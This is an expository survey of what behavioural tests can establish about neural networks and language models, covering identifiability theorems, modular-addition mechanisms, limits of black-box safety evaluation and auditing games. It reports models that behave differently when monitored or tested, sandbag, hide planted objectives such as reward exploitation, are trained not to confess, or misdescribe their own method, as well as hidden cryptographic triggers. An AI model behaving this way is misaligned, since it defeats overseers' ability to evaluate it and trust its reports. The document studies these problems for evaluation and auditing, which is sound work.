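In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The theorem behind it applies to networks of any depth, provided that every unit's boundary shows up as a kink in the output and the boundaries of any two connected units cross.

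### Results for attention layers

Language models also contain attention layers, each with several heads. A head gives every token xᵢ a score relative to the current token q, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the tokens' values. The score is xᵢᵀWq, where W is the product of the key and query matrices. Only this product affects the output, so we can multiply one of the two matrices by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other.

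*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that, for almost all weights, any two attention layers that compute the same function are related by known symmetries like this one. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) describes the corresponding symmetries for grouped-query attention, a common design in which several heads share keys and values.

In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) show how to recover the heads of a single attention layer from its outputs. They send one slightly altered token followed by m copies of another token. Apart from a constant, each head adds c × r/(m + r) to the output, where r depends on the head's scores and c on its values. For H heads, the outputs for 2H different values of m are enough to separate these contributions. Repeating this with other tokens shows which contributions belong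 to the same head. If each token is a list of d numbers, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 131,057 for 8 heads and 64 numbers per token.

These queries use arbitrary lists of numbers as tokens, whereas a user of a language model can send only tokens from its vocabulary. The guarantee of exact recovery also requires exact outputs. With rounded outputs, the error in the recovered weights can be far larger than the rounding error, especially if two heads have nearly the same scores.

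*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) still described the question as open for deep non-linear attention. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, October 2026) settled it for stacks of single-head softmax attention layers with nothing between them. For almost all weights, the function a stack computes determines each layer's score matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value matrices.

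In practice, the effect of later layers may be too small to measure. In a stack of four layers, the last score matrix affects only terms of degree 55 or higher in the input. Shrinking the input to a tenth of its size shrinks the leading term by a factor of 10⁵⁵, which puts it far below any rounding error. For exceptional weights, a layer can make all the tokens identical, so the score matrices after it have no effect. Konda points out that an audit of inputs and outputs couldn't even determine whether such a matrix is zero.

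None of these theorems covers a complete language model, which combines many heads per layer with feed-forward layers, skip connections and normalisation. More is known about the final hidden layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final layers that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that if latent concepts generated the text, and the text almost determines them, then a perfect predictor's final layer is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts given the text so far. This result describes the information that reaches the final layer, but many different computations in the earlier layers could produce that information.

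### Building equivalent networks

The theorems for feed-forward networks assume that the observer knows the type of architecture and the function's value for every input, that no units are redundant, and that the weights are not exceptional. We can construct a different network with the same outputs by breaking any of these assumptions.

Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), two ReLU units can carry any number through an extra layer unchanged. Deeper networks with the same outputs therefore exist for every ReLU network. An observer who doesn't know the network's depth can't rule these out from its outputs, and commercial providers often don't publish the architecture.

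We can replace a unit that has an outgoing weight of 2 with two copies whose outgoing weights add up to 2, such as 0.5 and 1.5, without changing the network's output. Attention heads with equal scores work the same way, so Kim and Kim merge them and recover only the sum of their values.

We can add two identical units to a network, with outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions to the output cancel, whatever the units compute. They could detect whether the prompt is in French, for example, and no test of the outputs would reveal this. If someone later deleted one unit, or fine-tuning changed one of the weights, the outputs could change abruptly.

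A network can work as a lookup table. If the inputs are lists of n bits, we can give each list its own unit. The unit adds the input bits where its list has a 1, subtracts the input bits where its list has a 0, subtracts one less than the number of 1s in its list, and applies ReLU. The result is 1 for its own list and 0 for every other. The outgoing weights hold the answers, so the network can reproduce any function of n bits with at most 2ⁿ units.

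Removing redundant units doesn't always make a network's weights unique. Grillo and Montúfar construct ReLU networks that are minimal, meaning no smaller version of the architecture computes the same function. The weights of these networks can still vary continuously without changing the function.

The assumption about exceptional weights is also less safe for trained networks than for random ones. A theorem that holds for almost all weights does not cover the rest, and training can produce regular patterns that random draws almost never would. If a provider stores each weight in 8 bits, it can take only 256 values, so exact coincidences are common.

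For language models, the hardest assumption to meet is that the function is known everywhere. XOR shows why. With inputs of 0 or 1, each of these networks computes it correctly:

- ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)
- ReLU(A + B) − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

The units of the first network compute "A without B" and "B without A", so it follows the two-case procedure. The second network adds the inputs and corrects the result when both are 1. If a tester set both inputs to 0.5, the first network would return 0 and the second would return 1. The theorems assume that a tester can use such inputs. But a tester who can send only bits can't distinguish the networks, just as a language model's user, who can send only tokens, can't test inputs that lie between tokens. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) therefore defines identifiability relative to a particular set of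 inputs, which can be finite.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Trained networks also reach the same answers in different ways. The best-studied example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-authors found that a small transformer had learned to do this by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. Both methods place the numbers evenly around a circle.

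- The "clock" method adds the two angles. The logit for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and this is highest when c is correct.
- The "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. The logit is the same cosine multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the distance of the halfway point from the centre.

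The second method is therefore less confident when the two numbers are far apart. On a 12-hour clock, these sums all equal 8:

| Sum | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails for 1 + 7, because the halfway point between opposite numbers is the centre of the circle. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues removed circles from one pizza network and found that its accuracy was 100% with all six, 91.4% with three and 32.8% with only one.

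To tell the methods apart, they looked at the logit of the correct answer for every pair of numbers. They measured how much this logit varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, and divided that by how much it varied across all pairs. The result, called distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network.

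This test uses only outputs. The two networks always choose the same answer but give it different logits, so they are not functionally equivalent. An observer could tell them apart from the full logits but not from the answers alone. The test works because researchers had already identified the two candidate methods by looking inside networks. On its own, a low value shows only that the logits depend on the difference, which some third method could also cause.

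Zhong and colleagues used a second test, which does require white-box access. It measures how similarly the logits respond to changes in the internal representations of the first and second numbers. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

A network's design influences which method it learns. The pizza network had fixed attention, which gives every token the same weight, and the clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and it is less clear how these compute the answer.

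A good fit to one method's formulas can be misleading. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from the clock and pizza methods and found that each method's formulas explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. In the networks it trained to add modulo 31, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, and adding the pizza formulas to the clock formulas barely improved the fit.

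### Whether the clock and the pizza are one method

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two methods are versions of a single one. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of units responds to a set of possible answers that are neighbours on one of the circles. Each circle rules out different wrong answers, and together they leave only the right one. They proved that the number of circles required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

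Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and examined the inputs to their first layer of ReLU units. For a given circle, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points formed the same disc, as the pizza method predicts. The clock method predicts a ring, and they conclude that it doesn't occur naturally. They also trained hundreds of new networks, and neither of the 2023 tests always separated those with fixed attention from those with ordinary attention.

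The new measurements still show a difference. The two kinds of network were only about 0.03 apart in how their first-layer units respond, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. But they were 0.78 apart on the white-box test from 2023. The paper's table labels this a very strong difference, although its text describes the networks as very close under all metrics.

Both sides can be right because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Two programs can run the same search but store their data differently, and whether they count as the same method depends on how much detail the description includes. Clock and pizza networks compute the same intermediate quantities at an early stage, but not throughout the computation. A claim that two networks use the same mechanism can therefore be tested only if it specifies the level of detail.

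### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour, so its outputs across all pixels form the picture. Each hidden unit's activations can be displayed as a picture in the same way.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues then set up a second network with the same layers and activation functions but random starting weights. They trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's output, and the two pictures look identical.

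The hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing any one weight in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network computes the two halves separately and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

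The researchers chose which weights to show in the paper, but also published all the others. Two more images from Picbreeder gave similar results. They also examined the units in a different coordinate system, in case the disorder came only from the choice of axes, but the trained network was still disorderly. The trained network's output may not match the original exactly at every pixel, so the experiment demonstrates very close agreement rather than strict functional equivalence.

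Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may be fractured too, and that this would hinder learning and creativity. Their evidence that language models are fractured is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that the model used different procedures for the two questions. But a single procedure that sometimes misread its inputs could have produced the same mistakes.

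A more recent result conflicts with the fracture hypothesis, at least for addition in one model. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and co-authors found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for several kinds of addition, including ordinary sums and questions like which month comes six months after August. The fracture hypothesis would predict separate mechanisms.

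### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

A large language model's description of its own method can also differ from the method it uses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other finds its last digit from a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. An estimate of 92, for example, would be enough to give 95, the nearest number ending in 5.

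When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This method gives the right answer, but it doesn't match the paths the researchers found. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

Both methods give the same answer for every pair of two-digit numbers as long as the estimate is always off by less than 5. An observer who saw only the answers and the explanation would have good reason to believe that the school method was used. Errors of exactly 10 would not show which method was used, because a bad estimate tends to produce them and so does a forgotten carry.

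### Anderson's mimicry argument and Block's lookup table

Psychologists and philosophers argued about the same problem decades earlier. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine objects using picture-like or sentence-like representations. John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour can't settle the question. Given a theory of the format in which the mind stores information and the process it applies to that information, we can build a rival theory with a different format, as long as each item in one format corresponds to exactly one item in the other. The rival's process converts the information to the first format, applies the first theory's process, and converts the result back. Both theories then predict the same behaviour.

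Rewriting a language model's last hidden layer without changing any logit, as described earlier, is an example of this construction. Anderson accepted that decisive physiological evidence could settle the question, and white-box access to a model is comparable to such evidence.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the stronger claim that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns the next line. It would converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations did all of the thinking.

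Critics replied that such rivals are unrealistic. Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth objected in 1979 that Anderson's rival theories have to convert between formats, which takes time, so reaction times could count against them. Block's machine would need far more storage than the universe could hold. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a long enough conversation can rule out a lookup table if we assume a limit on the machine's size. Block had already dismissed the objection about size as irrelevant, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and even an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition. But someone who wants to infer a real system's mechanism from its behaviour can use these limits on time and storage.

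### Testing the reply on networks of known size

The limits help more with some tasks than with others. The table compares the storage a lookup table would need for each task with the size of a network that does it. The language model in the comparison has 7 billion 16-bit weights.

| Task | Lookup table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 59 | 2.6 kilobytes | At least 30 kilobytes |
| Adding two numbers below 100 | 10 kilobytes | 14 gigabytes |
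| Adding two ten-digit numbers | About 4 × 10²⁰ bytes | 14 gigabytes |
| Most likely next token after any two tokens | 21 gigabytes | 14 gigabytes |
| Most likely next token after any three tokens | 2 million gigabytes | 14 gigabytes |

(The first network has 128 numbers of 32 bits for each of the 59 inputs, without counting its other weights. The last two rows assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.)

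The critics are right about the language model as a whole. Even for two-token prompts, a complete lookup table would be too big, so the model must use some regularity in the text. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers can't be using a complete lookup table either, for the same reason.

A limit on size does not rule out lookup tables for small tasks. A lookup table for modular addition would take up less than a tenth of the space of the network that Zhong and colleagues trained, so a size limit would exclude both the clock and the pizza before it excluded the table. A language model has room for thousands of tables as large as the one for two-digit sums. Claude's path for the last digit uses stored sums, and a hundred of them cover every pair of digits. A model that is far too small to store the answer to every possible question can therefore still use lookup tables for many of the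 questions in a test.

Limiting size also can't distinguish between networks of the same size. The two skull networks have the same number of units in every layer, and networks of the same width can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm. Choosing the smallest network doesn't always help either, because Grillo and Montúfar's minimal networks still have more than one possible set of weights.

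Reaction times are less informative for transformers than for people. People take longer over harder problems, and the pattern of delays is evidence about the steps they take. A standard transformer performs the same number of operations for any two prompts of the same length, so it takes the same time to produce the next token for 2 + 2 as for 36 + 59. Its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take before the next token, which rules out methods with very long chains of steps. This limit doesn't rule out the school method for 36 + 59, which needs only one carry, from the last digits. Lindsey and co-authors could reject that method because they looked inside the model.

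## What behavioural tests of a language model can establish

Most people who evaluate a language model can't look inside it as Lindsey and co-authors did. They send prompts, read the replies, and try to infer how the model would respond to other prompts, what its goals are, or how it works.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Suppose a model is safe except under some rare condition, such as a particular kind of request. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly this can mislead an evaluator, using three quantities:

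- ε is the probability that a test prompt meets the condition.
- δ is the probability that a prompt in real use meets it, which can be much higher.
- L is the difference in average loss between prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't. Loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on roads that rarely have snow, and a customer then uses it where it snows on nearly every trip.

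A passive evaluator draws m test prompts at random. Compare the unsafe model with a safe one that gives the same outputs whenever the condition is absent. With probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, no test prompt meets the condition, and the evaluator then sees exactly what the safe model would have produced. The two models' risks in real use differ by at least δL, so any estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava proves that, whatever the method of estimation, the expected error for the worse of the two cases is at least

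(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

(The argument above would support a factor of 1/2 instead of 1/4.)

Suppose the condition occurs in 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 10 real prompts, and raises the unsafe model's average loss by 0.5 when it occurs. The unsafe model's risk is then 0.05 higher than the safe model's. After 1,000 tests, the expected error is at least 0.011. After 30,000 tests, this lower bound falls to about 0.0006.

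An adaptive evaluator chooses each prompt based on the earlier replies. To show that this need not help, Srivastava assigns the condition to prompts at random, so that each new prompt has probability ε of meeting it, however the evaluator chose it. The expected error is then at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε). This bound contains ε instead of δ because a condition assigned at random is, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests. In the example the bound is at most 0.0000125, so it concerns a risk that was already tiny.

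In practice, the conditions that trigger a behaviour usually follow some pattern, and an evaluator who suspects the pattern can write prompts to match. But a designer could deliberately hide the trigger. Srivastava describes a model that is unsafe only when one part of the prompt solves a puzzle contained in another part. Someone with a secret key can solve every such puzzle and so trigger the behaviour at will, while an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of finding it. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and requires that the evaluator can't create a puzzle and its solution together.

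If each independent random test has probability ε of meeting the condition, it takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests to meet it at least once with probability 1 − η. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests, because ln 20 is roughly 3. A 99% chance takes about 46,000.

If 30,000 random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail almost a thousand times a day. The inference assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts and that the tester would recognise a failure.

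These limits arise because tests cover only some of the possible prompts, and they are a different problem from observational equivalence. The safe and unsafe models give different outputs on every prompt that meets the condition, so a single such prompt would distinguish them. No amount of data on the observed variables can distinguish two latent graphs that are observationally equivalent.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

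The rare condition could also be that no test is taking place. Then ε is zero, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal statistically related to whether a test is taking place. The signal can be as simple as the style of the prompts, so a model can meet the definition without having any concept of a test.

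The paper then asks what a test can verify. An alignment hypothesis specifies how a model would behave in every possible interaction. It is verifiable under a test if no other hypothesis implies the same distribution of test results. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The test covers a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's policy, meaning its rule for choosing responses, can depend on the signal.
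3. Two hypotheses exist whose policies agree on every interaction in the test and disagree on others.

It concludes that the test can't distinguish these two hypotheses. Passing therefore shows only that a model belongs to a class of policies that comply under that test.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two policies agree throughout a test, their results have the same distribution, even if the models ignore the signal. So the theorem adds little to the fact that a finite test checks only finitely many cases. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and stresses that behavioural tests remain informative.

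A tester who samples prompts at random can normally draw conclusions about untested prompts of the same kind. Evaluation awareness can make those conclusions wrong, because the model may respond to signs of the test itself. In the paper's toy example, an agent crosses a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts in real use. An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing passes every test, and so does one that needs guardrails to find its way. Testing a few layouts without guardrails would expose both agents, but testing another thousand with guardrails would not.

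Santos-Grueiro also uses the small open model Llama-3.2-3B to show that a language model can comply fully when an evaluation is explicit and behave differently when it isn't. Larger models sometimes do something similar without anyone having set out to demonstrate it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that their behaviour sometimes changes depending on whether they are being monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

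Santos-Grueiro's paper also gives a bound, more useful than the theorem, on how much behaviour can differ between testing and real use. The bound depends on how well the available signals separate the two situations. If I is the mutual information between the signals and the situation, measured in nats, the probability of any response can differ by at most √(2I).

Suppose half of all interactions are tests, and the only sign of a test is a cue that is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, so the probability of any response can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and other interactions. If the cue is always right, I is 0.69 and the formula gives a number above 1, which places no limit on the difference.

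Testers can therefore make their results more trustworthy by making tests hard to tell from real use, for example by reusing real prompts. For rare harms, though, the standard is extremely strict. To rule out a difference of 1 in 10,000 this way, the cue would have to distinguish tests from real use correctly no more than 50.005% of the time.

### One policy, many goals

Even an observer who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation couldn't work out its goals without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

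Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy. The same policy can also have several explanations that sound much more natural. For example, an assistant that agrees with its users even when they are wrong might aim to please them and do it well, or it might aim to tell the truth but trust what users say too much.

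When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. They give three absurd pairs that fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | It has no goal and agrees by reflex |
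| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Its goal is to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It dislikes exactly what it does, and always does what it dislikes most |

Any pair that fits π contains enough information to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

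Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a planner and reward pair from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before planning, the policy stays the same and the program barely gets longer. An agent that tries to please people and succeeds therefore behaves the same as one that tries to annoy them and always fails.

These proofs assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. In a contrived language, any chosen pair could be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe many specific biases, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair ties with the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't select it.

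The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, where a wrong answer could do harm. If such a machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its shortfall in reward at least half the largest possible. The same argument applies to people who try to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour.

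More data can help with rare conditions, but not here, because the observer already has all of it. The ambiguity still matters because the pairs imply different behaviour if someone changes the agent. Suppose developers made the agreeable assistant much better at noticing its users' mistakes. It would start correcting them if its goal was to tell the truth, but would keep agreeing if its goal was to please.

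Assumptions about the planner can remove most of the ambiguity. If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour in a wide enough range of environments determines its reward function, apart from changes of scale or an added constant, which don't affect its choices. People agree fairly often about one another's goals and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't be learned from observation alone.

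### Choosing between specified rivals

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer considers every possible explanation. Most testers have only a few in mind, and then behaviour can be decisive.

Observing an output once refutes any proposed mechanism that can't produce it. For example, if a model reliably answers ten-digit sums but has too little storage for a table of all the answers, it can't be using a complete lookup table. When mechanisms predict only probabilities, the tester can compare their likelihoods, which are the probabilities they assigned to the observed outputs.

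Suppose a model does well on published maths problems, and a tester wants to know whether it memorised the answers or learned a general method. Assume the memorisation hypothesis predicts that the model will solve 95% of published problems and 10% of new ones, while the general-method hypothesis predicts that it will solve 90% of both. The table shows three possible results of a ten-question test.

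| Result | Likelihood if memorised | Likelihood if general method | Ratio in favour of general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 published problems solved | 0.315 | 0.387 | 1.2 |
| 8 of 10 new problems solved | 0.00000036 | 0.194 | 531,441 |
| 5 of 10 new problems solved | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 1 |

The published problems barely help to distinguish memorisation from a general method, because either would lead to success on them. After the model solves eight new problems, even a tester who initially thought memorisation a thousand times likelier should favour a general method by about 500 to 1.

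If the model solved five new problems, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the result would have a probability of only about 1 in 670 under either hypothesis. The tester should then look for a third explanation, such as a method that works for only some types of problem.

The second result shows that the model has a method that works on new problems of this kind. It doesn't show which method, because the result is equally likely under every method with a 90% success rate. To narrow down the possibilities, the tester has to think of particular methods and find inputs on which they would produce different outputs, as in the test that distinguished clock networks from pizza networks.

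### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the policy and the environment and tries to infer the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover the environment from the policy and the goals. The tester sets the goals rather than inferring them, and an assumed minimum level of competence replaces the unknown planner.

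In their setting, taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A table of these probabilities for every s, a and s′ would be a complete model of the environment. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other
- its probabilities don't change over time
- the agent can see the current state, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal
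- the agent can pursue goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences
- for each of these goals, its probability of success is at least 1 − q times the best possible, where q is its failure rate.

The tester learns the probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's environment contains a sticky switch that works 70% of the time. The tester asks the robot to achieve one of two outcomes over 100 presses, either that the switch works at most k times or that it works more than k times. The robot's first action must show which outcome it is aiming for. The robot can't influence whether a press works, so it does best to pick the likelier outcome. An optimal robot picks "more than k" when k is 69 or less, and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. The tester can infer from the change at 70, without pressing the switch, that it works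 about 70% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any agent that meets the assumptions determine an estimate of each probability P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − q)) ).

For the switch, with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals 101 sub-goals deep, and at most 0.02 if it can handle goals 1,001 deep. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more competent or can pursue longer goals. For rare events, the error can still be large relative to P, so even a competent agent's choices may reveal little about unlikely transitions.

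Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent's goals concern only the next step, even its optimal choices place no useful limit on the probabilities.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the goals got deeper, at the rate the theorem would suggest.

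*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. This makes sense because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two outcomes would reveal nothing about the switch, yet it would succeed at the robot's task half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

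These conclusions, drawn from behaviour alone, rule out an agent that is good at long-term goals but whose choices carry no information about how its environment works. They don't show where the agent stores this information or in what form. The extraction procedure takes only the agent's choices as input, so it returns the same model of the environment for any two agents that choose alike, even if one of them is a table that lists an action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

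Most uses of a language model also don't fit the theorem's assumptions. A conversation has no short list of states that the model can fully observe, and the user may not have a well-defined goal. The theorem would be easier to apply to a language model acting as an agent in a game or a simple simulation, where a tester could set goals and measure success.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

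In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden property, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how well the auditors do.

In an auditing game that Marks and co-authors described in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In December 2025, AISI published the results of another game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in that game. Sandbagging is especially hard to detect from outputs alone, because the wrong answers of a model that holds back can look just like those of a weaker model.

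Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or showing a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the versions not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

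| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The unusual prompting methods were writing the beginning of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text outside any conversation. All three are black-box methods, but many chat services don't offer them.

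The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. When the training against confessing was stronger, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with this stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

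These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, in eight with a white-box tool that lists the concepts active in the network, and in 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the auditor discover this. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

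The success rates measure how well one AI auditor used each tool, so they do not show that outputs contain more information than internals. White-box access includes everything that black-box access does, so an ideal auditor would never do worse with an extra tool. The real auditor did worse because it followed false leads. It also never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The tools might rank differently with a better auditor.

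The results are also about finding behaviours, which show up in a model's outputs if the auditor tries the right prompts. An auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters its users hasn't discovered how the network produces the flattery. Even these findings may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that develop more gradually.

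### What a model says about itself

An auditor can also ask a model whether it has a hidden behaviour. The answer is another output, and its strength as evidence depends on how much more often models with the behaviour answer yes than models without it. Suppose 60% of models with the behaviour would answer yes, as would 5% of models without it. A yes is then 12 times as likely from a model with the behaviour as from one without it, and a no is about 2.4 times as likely from a model without it. If training lowers the 60% to 5%, neither answer is evidence about whether the model has the behaviour.

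In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, models often confessed readily at first but rarely did so after being trained not to confess. When the researchers changed activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents confessed more readily than those that had learned it from examples. This may be because the documents already described the behaviour, so a model could repeat the description without examining its own behaviour.

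A tester can check what a model admits about its behaviour against further outputs. If a model admits to inventing citations, the tester can ask it for citations and look them up. Reports about internal methods are harder to check this way, because a wrong report can fit every answer. Claude's account of how it adds, for example, was wrong but fit its answers.

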